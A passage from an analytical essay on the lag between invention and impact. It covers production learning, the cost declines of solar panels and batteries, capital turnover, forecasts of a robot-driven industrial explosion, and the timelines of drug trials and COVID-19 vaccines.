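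Each team at the plant wrote the problems it noticed on the line on a whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers came round and dealt with those they could fix at a reasonable cost. In their 2013 article, Levitt and colleagues concluded that workers were an important channel for knowledge but did not retain most of it themselves.

This knowledge did not transfer well between products. Seventeen weeks after the first model, the plant introduced a second with a similar frame and engine. The second model started with far more defects than the first had by then, and took four weeks to catch up. A third model, a specialised version of the first, still had about 16 defects per car in the last 12 weeks of the year, compared with 8 for the others.

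Under the sorting test, most of the car plant's early defects were due to missing knowledge, because the second shift avoided them once the line had been fixed. But people had found that knowledge by running the line, and it took them only weeks. A product can take decades to become cheap even if people at each new plant learn this quickly, because an industry may need many generations of designs and plants.

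### Taking apart the cost of solar panels and batteries

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, started from the panel itself instead of an experience curve. They broke its cost into parts and calculated how much each change had saved. In simplified form, their equation is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (power per panel × yield)

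Yield is the share of production that isn't faulty. Plant costs include labour, electricity, maintenance and wear on machinery. Doubling a plant's output lowers these costs by about 17 per cent per panel. In 2015 dollars, a solar panel cost $29.07 a watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

Several things changed at once, and the savings from each depended on the others. For instance, using less silicon saves more when silicon is expensive. Kavlak and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying an average cost for the period by the natural logarithm of each change. Between 1980 and 2001, efficiency (the share of the sunlight's energy that a panel turns into electricity) rose from 8 to 13 per cent, and ln(13/8) is 0.486. The average cost, calculated with logarithms for each of the three parts and then summed, was $12.33 a watt. Efficiency therefore saved about $6 a watt, or 24 per cent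 of the fall.

They then assigned each change to a broader cause:

| Change | 1980 | 2012 | Share of the fall | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 8% | 15.2% | 23% | Research |
| Cost of materials other than silicon | | | 21% | Half research, half scale |
| Silicon price per kilogram | $126 | $26 | 16% | Chip industry until 2001, then scale |
| Silicon used, as thickness including waste | 2.5 mm | 0.4 mm | 14% | Research |
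| Area of each wafer | 90 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% | Research |
| Yearly output of a typical plant | 1 MW | 1,000 MW | 11% | Scale |
| Yield | 75% | 95% | 7% | Learning by doing |

A leftover term for plant costs raised the total slightly, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Altogether, research accounted for 59 per cent of the fall, economies of scale for 22 per cent and learning by doing for 7 per cent. Scale mattered more later: for 2001 to 2012, the entries add up to about 46 per cent for scale and 43 per cent for research.

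These shares depend heavily on definitions. Kavlak and colleagues counted an improvement as learning by doing only if it was small and came from routine production. If a manufacturer noticed a problem during routine production but solved it on an experimental line, the solution counted as research. They accept that practice may also have helped to save silicon and enlarge the wafers. Counting both improvements entirely as learning by doing would raise its share to about 32 per cent and lower research's share to 34.

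The estimates also depend on the cost equation. For 1980 to 2001, Kavlak and colleagues attributed 8 per cent of the fall to plant size, but an earlier study by the energy researcher Gregory Nemet attributed 46 per cent to it. Nemet assumed that all of a panel's costs fell as plants grew, while Kavlak and colleagues assumed that only the costs other than materials did. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that the method leaves out chance meetings of people and events without which solar power would probably still be expensive. A cost equation can show that better cells saved money, but it can't explain why people developed them when they did.

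Research also depended on sales. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that expanded the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar power, led to about 60 per cent of the fall in cost. They assume that companies did half the research and would not have done it without a market. The assumption is rough, but even if company research had achieved nothing, scale and learning by doing would still account for about a third of the fall.

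The result is similar for lithium-ion batteries, whose price has fallen by about 97 per cent since they went on sale in the early 1990s. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) collected prices for cell components and applied the same kind of cost equation in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*. According to BEST Magazine's *MIT study lays out real reason behind lithium-ion batteries' rapid cost decline*, they attributed more than half of the fall to research, mostly in chemistry and materials, and the next largest share to economies of scale. Ziegler and colleagues think the price could fall further because chemists can combine electrode materials and electrolytes in so many ways, although the market may settle too early on chemistries already in production.

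*Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) traced 81 innovations since 1970 that affected the cost of a whole solar installation. Most originated outside the solar industry, pv magazine reports. Semiconductors and electronics were especially important sources. The 2018 study had estimated that at most 23 per cent of the fall in panel costs came from outside the industry. The two findings are compatible because the newer study counts small and large innovations equally and also covers installation. Some of the 81 innovations, such as faster permits, were administrative and would not have come from better science.

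### What a better design would have saved in 1980

Part of the fall in solar costs came from research, and that knowledge might have come sooner. Another part came from scale, which required someone to build plants and then keep them busy with orders. The solar equation can be used to estimate roughly how much the knowledge alone would have lowered costs.

If a manufacturer in 1980 had used the cell designs and methods of 2012 but kept its small plant, its 75 per cent yield and the 1980 silicon price, the equation puts its cost at about $4.50 a watt instead of $29. The industry reached roughly that cost in 2001. This estimate assumes the 2012 efficiency, wafer area and silicon use, and half of the reduction in the cost of other materials, measured in logarithms. If the manufacturer had instead had a plant of the 2012 size and cheaper materials from large suppliers, but kept its 1980 designs,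 its cost would have been about $17 a watt.

On these figures, complete designs could have brought solar panels forward by almost twenty years. The real time saving would have been smaller, because the 2012 methods needed saws and furnaces that nobody was making in 1980, and the equation leaves out the cost of developing them. Also, $4.50 was still more than four times the 2012 cost. The rest of the fall in cost had to come mostly from larger plants, cheaper silicon and better yields, and manufacturers would build larger plants only if they expected to sell the panels.

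Handing over a design is also easier than discovering it. An AI could probably have found some of the improvements, such as solar panel makers' use of the wire saw, by looking at other industries, but other improvements required measurements on real cells.

### Could simulation replace production experience?

If engineers could find a production line's faults in a computer model, a new plant might start with the costs of an experienced one. This looks plausible because routine production accounts for only 7 per cent of the fall in solar costs, and because the car plant's second shift quickly matched the first. Much of what the plant had learned was evidently in its tools, layout and procedures, which engineers can in principle work out in advance. Even a model that only picked out the likely trouble spots would be useful, since a fifth of the workstations caused more than 80 per cent of the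 defects and many of the worst stayed bad all year.

But the plant had already tried a more realistic test than any simulation. For a few weeks before volume production, it built a few dozen prototypes a week on the real line to find major problems and train the workers. The first cars made in volume still had about 70 defects each. The second and third models also started badly, even though engineers by then had months of records from the same line and workers. A simulation would have had to predict faults that prototypes and similar earlier models had failed to reveal.

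Some of those faults also involved people. One extra defect on a car led to about a tenth of a defect on the next car and measurably affected at least fifteen cars behind it. Levitt and colleagues suggest that a worker who stops to fix a problem has less time for the next car, or that a distracted worker stays distracted for a while. A science-only AI could predict that a bolt will not fit, but it would be worse at predicting how a hurried team will react.

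Simulation therefore seems more likely to shorten production learning than to replace it. It would save little time for cars, because the plant increased its cumulative production a hundredfold in eight weeks. It could save much more for products that firms build slowly. With a learning rate of 20 per cent, a firm that finishes one large power plant a year halves its cost per plant at about the ninth plant. If better analysis of each plant raised the rate to 30 per cent, the firm would reach that cost at the fourth plant, five years sooner.

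## Replacing old equipment and building new capacity

A better design changes little while most of an industry's output still comes from old equipment. Owners keep that equipment until replacing it is profitable, and manufacturers then need time to produce enough of the new kind. Both delays depend partly on how good the new design is.

### When it pays to scrap a working plant

The economist W. E. G. Salter set out the standard rule for replacement in 1960. As Ab. Rashid restates it in *Costs of Production and Labour Productivity* (1991), an old plant can stay in use until its running cost per unit reaches the full cost per unit of the best new plant. Full cost includes construction and a normal profit. The cost of building the old plant doesn't count, as with the mill owner's water wheel.

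Suppose an old plant costs £70 a unit to run. A new one would cost £40 a unit to run plus £40 in capital costs, for a total of £80. Replacing the old plant would waste £10 a unit, so the owner should keep it. If engineers then improve the design until the new plant's total cost is £65 a unit, the owner should scrap the old one, even if it could run for another twenty years.

In this example, better knowledge made the old plant worth replacing, though the plant itself hadn't changed. Under the sorting test, then, some of the delay from old equipment is due to missing knowledge. The new plant's full cost would also be £65 if its running costs stayed the same but engineers found a way to build it for less, so that capital added £25 a unit instead of £40.

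Rising wages can also make an old plant worth replacing. Suppose labour accounts for £40 of the old plant's £70 and only £15 of the new plant's £80. If wages rise by 40 per cent and the cost of building stays the same, both plants cost £86 a unit, and any further rise makes the old one worth scrapping. American wages jumped by more than 40 per cent after 1920, which may be one reason owners finally gave up their old shaft-driven factories.

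Even if an owner never does this calculation, competition will eventually make the old plant unprofitable. As rivals build plants with a full cost of £65, the price falls towards £65, which is below the old plant's running cost of £70. But until rivals have built enough of them, the price stays above £70 and the old plant still makes money. Salter's rule therefore predicts which plants will close, but not when.

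Experience with an old technology can also delay the switch to a new one. In *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, Atkeson and Kehoe (2007) modeled how a new technology spreads, basing the learning process on how American manufacturing plants develop as they age. Their model reproduces the main features of the slow transition after the Second Industrial Revolution, the wave of inventions that included electric power. But they found that other transitions would look similar only if people had already built up a great deal of knowledge about the old technology.

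Salter's rule suggests that a new design with a total cost of £80 would replace an old plant that costs £90 to run, but not if years of practice have cut the old plant's running cost to £70. The new plant may also start at £100 and need years of practice to reach £80. A technology should therefore spread faster when it doesn't compete with one that people have years of practice using, although this result comes from a model, not a comparison of many real transitions.

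### How fast equipment turns over

Capital turnover, the replacement of existing machines and buildings, follows simple arithmetic if owners wait for equipment to wear out. Let equipment last *L* years, with ages evenly spread, and let the industry grow by a fraction *g* a year. If everything bought from now on is of the new kind, its share of the stock after *t* years is

1 − (1 − *t*/*L*) / (1 + *g*)^*t*

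If equipment lasts 30 years and the industry grows 3 per cent a year, then after ten years a third of the original equipment has gone and the industry is 34 per cent larger. The surviving two-thirds make up about half of the stock (0.667/1.344), and the rest is new. Without growth, only a third would be new.

Service lives differ widely. These are rough figures, with the time it would take for half the stock to be new at 3 per cent growth:

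| Equipment | Typical life | Half the stock is new after |
|---|---|---|
| Computer server | 5 years | 2 years |
| Car | 15 years | 6 years |
| Machine tool | 20 years | 7–8 years |
| Solar panel | 30 years | 10 years |
| Large transformer | 40 years | 12 years |
| Factory building | 50 years | 13 years |

Real waits are usually longer, partly because a steadily growing industry owns more young equipment than old, so less of it is due for replacement. If the industry also grew by 3 per cent a year in the past, the new kind makes up about 44 per cent of its equipment after ten years. Buyers also rarely all switch to the new kind as soon as it is available.

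On the other hand, how long equipment stays in service depends partly on economics. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by the researcher Damon Binder, notes that much of the depreciation in official American statistics reflects obsolescence rather than physical wear. A good enough design could make an entire stock of equipment obsolete at once.

Owners would then face a shortage of new equipment. In the 30-year example, manufacturers normally supply about 6 per cent of the stock each year, half for replacement and half for growth. To replace everything within five years while the industry kept growing, they would have to supply about 23 per cent a year, nearly four times as much. After that, almost nothing would need replacing for decades. Manufacturers who expected this would hesitate to build the extra factories.

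### Nine doublings

A production ramp, the growth of output from the first units to mass supply, can take years even if nobody hesitates. A product with 0.1 per cent of its market has to grow 500-fold to reach 50 per cent, which takes about nine doubling times at a constant growth rate. If growth follows an S-curve and slows as the product approaches half the market, the ramp takes about ten times the initial doubling time.

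Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimated doubling times for five kinds of robot from production between 2022 and 2025. The last column multiplies them by nine:

| Product | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.5 years |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 7.5 years |
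| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 25 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 32 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 74 years |

The figure for humanoids is the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Robotic arms have sold slowly because the market is old, so their doubling time is weak evidence of how fast manufacturers could make them.

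Wars give a better idea of how fast manufacturers can expand when buyers want everything they can make. American fighter production was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and then by 2.8, doubling about every eight months. Synthetic rubber production grew from almost nothing by a factor of 4.65 a year, but building the industry still took four years, even with large government spending. American and European output of artillery shells had not been growing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but afterwards it grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its previous value. With a similar shock, output of four-legged robots would double every five to eight months, and output of the established products every 10 to 16 months.

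The time it takes to build new factories limits growth at the start. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money. They put the more usual time at 10 to 12 months, and the time for a new plant in most Western countries at two years or more. Converting an existing car plant can be much quicker. Ford switched a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

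Components can also hold up production. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, compact gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. If makers of humanoids took the world's entire supply of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 robots a year, 30 times current production. Reducers need precise machining but no clean rooms, so suppliers could expand faster than chip makers. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. These forecasts assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion.

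New capacity can take years to add even when engineers already know how to build it. In the mid-2020s, a new American power plant typically took about five years from applying for a grid connection to starting up, and buyers of large transformers often waited two to four years for delivery. The chip maker TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Software could speed up grid operators' technical studies of each connection application, but power plant developers also wait for permits, new power lines and agreement on who will pay. Transformer makers can build more factories, but they have reason to only if they expect the orders to last.

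### The argument for an industrial explosion

Several researchers think that AI could make physical growth far faster than in any of these examples. They argue that doubling a country's machines wouldn't double its output today, because there wouldn't be enough people to operate them. If machines could do all the work, factories could build more factories and the robots to run them, and growth would depend on how quickly they could do so.

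Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimated in *The Industrial Explosion* that the number of robots would double about once a year, given current physical technology and abundant AI to do the thinking. They based this on how long a dollar's worth of physical capital takes to produce a dollar's worth of new value. They thought a doubling time of a few years was more likely at the start, and noted that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled roughly every two years.

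A one-sector formula shows how the calculation works. If each dollar of yearly output, after paying for materials, requires *k* dollars of capital, and a fraction *d* of the capital wears out each year, then growth is

*s* × (1/*k* − *d*)

where *s* is the share of output that goes into additional capital once worn-out capital has been replaced. With *k* at 1.5, *d* at 6 per cent and *s* at 1, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year and doubles in about 14 months.

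Binder made a much more detailed calculation for *The AI Industrial Explosion*. American input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, and related statistics give its stocks of equipment and buildings. From data on 398 industries, he calculated the fastest rate at which they could all expand together if they reinvested everything and kept today's production methods. He then added costs and delays one at a time. Converted from his growth rates, the doubling times are:

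| Included in the calculation | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 18 months | 14 months |
| Plus consumption by people | 36 months | 26 months |

Binder assumes robots are cheap, so they make little difference. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years with plants running as they do now.

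The American economy could not start growing at this rate immediately, because it makes too little of the equipment it would need. Machinery is 1.1 per cent of output today but would be 17 per cent in the fastest-growing economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modelled the changeover without letting consumption fall below its present level. He used energy output as a measure of the whole economy, because every industry needs energy and power plants are slow to expand. With realistic delays and savings, energy output takes four to five years to double for the first time. With half of output saved and a construction delay of six months, it doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3.

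Taking apart existing buildings and machinery for reuse would save a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and taking apart houses would do little to help build factories.

Davidson and Hadshar also tried to estimate how fast robots might eventually multiply. They extended experience curves across a billionfold increase in robot production and got a doubling time of a few hours in their median case and less than a second in their most aggressive one. No factory could copy itself in less than a second, so this result mainly shows the risk of extending experience curves so far beyond the data. The one-year estimate doesn't depend on this extrapolation.

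### Objections and replies

Davidson and Hadshar's analysis assumes that 100 per cent of output is reinvested, which is easy to question. In reply to a reader, they wrote that only about 20 per cent is reinvested today and that keeping to this share would make robot doublings five times slower. A doubling that would have taken one year would then take five. The slowdown could be greater still, because most of today's investment only replaces worn-out capital.

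Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that people invest so little now because extra factories would have no workers. If robots could staff them, returns would be much higher, and competition between firms and countries would encourage saving. This is a plausible prediction about how people would behave, but input-output tables cannot confirm it. The higher saving would also have to last for years while households face rising prices for physical goods, which Binder expects at first.

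Another dispute is about robot hands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that none has shown much general dexterity and that current methods won't produce it, because human skill depends on a rich sense of touch from about 17,000 receptors in the hand. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that robot hands are worse than human ones but thinks most production can do without better ones. People farm and weld with prostheses made of two metal hooks, and manufacturers can bolt a tool directly to a machine's arm.

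In Binder's breakdown, more than half of the tasks in the occupations a self-reproducing economy would need are unnecessary or could be done remotely. About 6 per cent consist of operating vehicles and other machines, 8 per cent of inspecting things or reading instruments, and 33 per cent of moving about and working by hand. Half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can arrange parts and machines to suit a robot. The rest is outdoors or in maintenance, which is harder for robots because every fault is different. Even in factories, no machine yet routes a complete bundle of electrical cables from end to end. Binder did not check whether existing machines could do each construction task, so his view that robots could do them is a judgement.

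Binder thinks growth could continue for a long time even if a few tasks could not be automated. When machines do 19 tasks out of 20, the workers they free can all move to the twentieth, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. But by the same reasoning, if AI did only the work that can be done remotely, people would still have to do about 47 per cent of all work, and output could little more than double. The calculation also assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining jobs and move to where they are. A former office worker, for example, might have to become a competent maintenance electrician in another state.

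Materials seem a weaker objection. Binder estimates that mining copper for an economy ten times today's size would need about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne, but aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is scarcer, and reserves could not support much more than a doubling of the world's capital stock. Switching to nuclear power, or to solar power with batteries, would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 17 or 18 months, before counting construction delays and consumption.

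Binder treats slow adoption as a minor problem, because a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But those years matter a lot to anyone trying to explain the lag between invention and impact. He also argues that regulation can't stop the process, since some state or country would allow it and become much richer. That may be true of the world as a whole, but any particular country could still be slow to give permission. American power plants, for example, wait years for grid connections even though their owners are eager to sell electricity.

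A forum member who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. This seems right. The calculation gives strong reasons to think that steel, machinery and construction could expand much faster than they do now, provided machines can do the work. An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth (more than 30 per cent a year) this century at about even. It warned against high confidence because the models have never been tested at such growth rates.

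### What engineering alone could speed up

Much of the industrial explosion argument depends on more than good engineering. Yearly doubling would require machines to replace almost the whole industrial workforce, investors to put most of the output into new capacity, and governments to let them build. Davidson and Hadshar also expect an early gain from AI that directs human workers. They suggest it might double what individuals produce and triple output again through better-run firms, though they doubt that factories would multiply six times as fast as a result. An AI with no understanding of people would be poorly suited to directing workers.

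Engineers can still change several of the factors that determine the doubling time. In Binder's model, with plants running day and night and no delay for equipment, cutting the average wait for new buildings from two years to six months shortens the doubling time from 17 months to 12. Building factories from standard modules might achieve some of that reduction without any new robots. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if builders also use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and better production methods. Shorter-lived equipment makes sense in a fast-changing economy because a machine designed to last 30 years is a poor investment if a different one will be needed in five.

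Better engineering could also make automation easier. One reader of Binder's series observed that robots are hard to train in simulation because the simulated physics is inaccurate, and that fixing this takes mostly physics and programming. Designers might also use fewer reducers in each robot, which would raise the limit on robot production even before suppliers built new factories.

Better engineering could substantially shorten the time needed to scale up production of an ordinary product, but the process could still take many years. Suppose output doubles every 24 months, and each doubling takes eight months for finance and permits, six for design and ten for construction. Nine doublings in sequence would take 18 years. Halving the time for design and construction would reduce the total to 12 years. Even if both were instant, finance and permits would still take six years.

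## Testing and approval

A company can sell a new medicine only after years of trials in people, and most drugs fail them. This delay doesn't fit neatly into the sorting test, because even a perfect drug must be tested before anyone knows that it works. Trials also reveal the right dose and the side effects, but only as fast as patients' bodies respond, which is a physical constraint. The law sets how much of this knowledge a company needs, which is a social constraint. Since 1962, American law has required well-controlled studies showing that a drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe. Penicillin reached millions of patients by 1945 without having to meet that standard.

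### What fills the years

Developers first look for a molecule that acts on some target in the body, usually a protein, and test it on cells and animals. Phase I trials check its safety in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase II looks for a suitable dose and the first signs of benefit in patients, and Phase III measures the benefit in much larger numbers. A regulator then reviews the results. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, published these averages for 2011 to 2020:

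| Stage | Average time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

The four stages take 10.5 years, and about 8 per cent of the drugs that enter Phase I get through all of them. Before the first stage, chemists usually need three to five years to get from a target to a molecule worth testing in animals, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a review of AI in drug discovery.

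Patients take a drug for only a small part of the nine years that the three trial phases last on average. One example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine (2026), which designed the drug with AI, announced in September 2026 that it had treated the first Phase III patient. Patients took the drug for 12 weeks in Phase II and will take it for 52 weeks in Phase III. With a few weeks for Phase I, the time spent waiting for the drug to act in the body comes to about sixteen months, or a seventh of the nine-year average.

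Recruiting patients takes up much of the remaining time, because hospitals have to find people at the right stage of the disease who are willing to risk getting a placebo. Insilico's Phase II trial enrolled 71 people for a 12-week treatment. The company treated the first patient in mid-2023 and reported results in late 2024, well over a year later.

Setting up a trial also takes time, because each hospital needs a contract, trained staff and ethical approval. In 2025, when setup in Britain took more than 250 days, the government set a target of 150. In the United States, an ethics board and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must both review a first trial in people. Australia lets most early trials start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Teslo reports in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Australian sites begin treating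 people about twice as fast, though this figure comes from informal interviews with people in the industry.

The FDA aims to review a new kind of drug within ten months, or six if the drug has priority, after a two-month check that the application is complete. The average is longer because the agency sometimes asks for more data and the company has to apply again.

### How many patients a trial needs

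The size of a trial depends mostly on how well the drug works compared with how much patients differ from one another. Suppose a trial compares two equal groups, one on the drug and one on a placebo. Write *δ* for the average difference the drug makes and *σ* for the standard deviation of the outcome among patients. The number needed in each group is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (*σ*/*δ*)² ≈ 21 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

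The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 1.28 gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The ratio is squared because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. Detecting a difference half as large requires half the error, which takes four times as many patients. A drug twice as effective therefore needs a quarter as many.

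Trials in pulmonary fibrosis measure forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. Suppose that changes over a year have a standard deviation of 300 millilitres and that the hospitals together recruit 40 patients a month:

| Average benefit after a year | Patients needed | Time until the last one finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mL | 4,200 | 117 months |
| 60 mL | 1,050 | 38 months |
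| 120 mL | 260 | 19 months |
| 240 mL | 66 | 14 months |

Doubling the benefit from 30 to 60 millilitres saves more than six years. Doubling it again to 120 saves another 19 months, and doubling it to 240 saves only five months more, because every patient still has to be followed for a year.

Admilparant, another drug for the disease, shows how a weak or moderate effect can leave doubts even after a large trial. Its Phase III trial included about 1,255 people. Johnson (2026) reports in *ALOFT-IPF* that patients on the lower dose lost significantly less lung capacity than those on placebo, but the result for the higher dose was not statistically significant. With about 420 people in each of three groups, and the same assumptions as in the table, the trial could reliably detect a benefit of about 67 millilitres. If the true benefit was near or below that, chance could easily have made the result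 significant for one dose and not the other.

When a trial measures a rare event, such as a broken hip, it has to run until enough events have occurred. If the drug multiplies the rate of fractures by *h*, a trial with equal groups needs about 42/(ln *h*)² fractures in total. To show that a drug halves the rate, it needs about 87. If 1 per cent of untreated people have such a fracture each year, researchers must follow about 3,900 people for three years to see that many. For a drug that prevents only a fifth of fractures, they would have to follow about 31,000 people for the same time.

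The number of patients needed to test a drug's safety doesn't depend on how well the drug works. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so ruling out a risk of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 people. For drugs taken for years, international guidelines recommend treating about 1,500 people in all, including at least 100 for a full year.

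### Would better drugs get through faster?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow in large part because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work. He expects drugs that work well to need about a year from start to finish. This is part of his wider forecast that AI could compress decades of medical progress into five to ten years.

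The sample-size formula and the history of some very good drugs support Amodei on the size of trials. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug and one of the most successful cancer drugs ever made, restored normal blood counts in nearly every patient who took an adequate dose in Phase I. Doctors gave it to the first patient in June 1998, and the FDA approved it in May 2001, after a review of about ten weeks and without waiting for a finished Phase III trial. That took less than three years, compared with an average of more than ten, but it was still nearly three times as long as Amodei's one year.

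Teslo objects that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of the trial. Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7 per cent of Phase III trials succeed. Yet those trials usually enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development.

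This shows that reliable drugs can have slow trials, but it doesn't fully answer Amodei. The osteoporosis drugs have a good chance of success but only a moderate effect, often measured against patients who already take something else. By the fracture formula, a drug that prevented 90% of fractures would need a trial of only about 1,400 people for one year. The formula is rough when there are few fractures, and bone takes time to rebuild, but such a drug would still need a much smaller trial. The safety requirement would then determine the trial's size.

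Skin disease is a better test because the benefit shows within months. Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, clears the skin of many patients, so a few hundred people would have been enough to show that it works. But its Phase III evidence comes from nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). People may take such a pill for decades, and doctors want to know about uncommon side effects and how it compares with rival treatments.

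A drug with a small effect can also get through a trial quickly if patients are easy to recruit. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first COVID-19 patient on 19 March 2020, and on 16 June its organisers announced that dexamethasone, an old steroid, saved lives. Within 28 days, 22.9 per cent of the patients on the drug had died, compared with 25.7 per cent of those on usual care. Detecting this difference took 6,425 patients. The organisers recruited them in three months because most of the country's large hospitals took part, the forms were short and doctors already knew the drug's side effects. Amodei's claim therefore seems about half right. A weak drug needs a large trial, but how long a large trial takes depends mostly on how hospitals and regulators organise it.

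### The COVID-19 vaccines by date

Amodei cites the messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which carry instructions for cells to make a viral protein, as an example of how fast an effective product can go. There were two, one from Moderna and one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech:

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Chinese scientists release the virus's genome | 0 |
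| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle their vaccine's sequence | 3 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 66 |
| 27 July | Both large trials begin | 199 |
| 9 November | Pfizer announces its first results | 304 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 327 |
| 11 December | The FDA authorises it for emergency use | 336 |
| 23 August 2021 | The FDA gives it full approval | 591 |

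The design took three days, about 1 per cent of the time to American authorisation. Amodei's figure of nine months fits the time between the first injection and that authorisation.

Testing took only months for several reasons. Pfizer combined all its phases in one study, so it didn't have to stop and plan between them. Regulators read the data as they came in. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and Pfizer about 44,000, helped by enormous public interest. The American government paid for much of Moderna's work and ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer in July, so the companies could build up production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Most of that money would have been wasted if the vaccines had failed, but the companies didn't have to skip any safety testing.

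The vaccines' effectiveness saved little time. Pfizer announced its first results from 94 cases of COVID-19, but the infection was spreading so fast that the count reached its final total of 170 about a week later, with 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. A weaker vaccine that needed all 170 cases would have had to wait about another week for its efficacy results. The overall delay would have been shorter, because the FDA had also asked for a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, which Pfizer did not have until around 20 November.

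Amodei thinks the vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months. Two months after the genome's release, nobody had received a dose. Even two months after the first injection, the large trials had not started, so regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels or on deliberately infecting volunteers. That might have been a good gamble in a pandemic, but regulators would have known much less when they made the decision.

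The three-day design also relied on about thirty years of research. In 1990 scientists showed that mRNA injected into a mouse's muscle made the muscle produce a protein. But the body's defences attacked the mRNA, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported a chemical change that largely prevented this. The mRNA also needed a coating to get it into cells, and the FDA approved the first drug with a similar fatty coating in 2018. Earlier work on related coronaviruses had shown how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. A scientist given the virus's genome in 2000 could not have designed the same vaccine in three days, and probably not in three years.

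The lag continued after authorisation. Pfizer cut its 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because raw materials arrived later than planned. About half of Americans had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by the end of May 2021, and about half of the world's population had by early November. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten had received a dose by the end of that year.

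### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

AI has so far shortened drug discovery more than drug testing. Companies that use AI had brought 75 drugs or vaccines into clinical trials by September 2025, according to a Boston Consulting Group count cited in Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have approved a new drug designed mainly by AI.

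Zasocitinib may become the first approved drug designed with AI, depending on what counts as AI. The companies Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it using physics simulations combined with machine learning, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion. In June 2026 it beat Sotyktu, a rival pill that acts on the same protein, in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The FDA is due to decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

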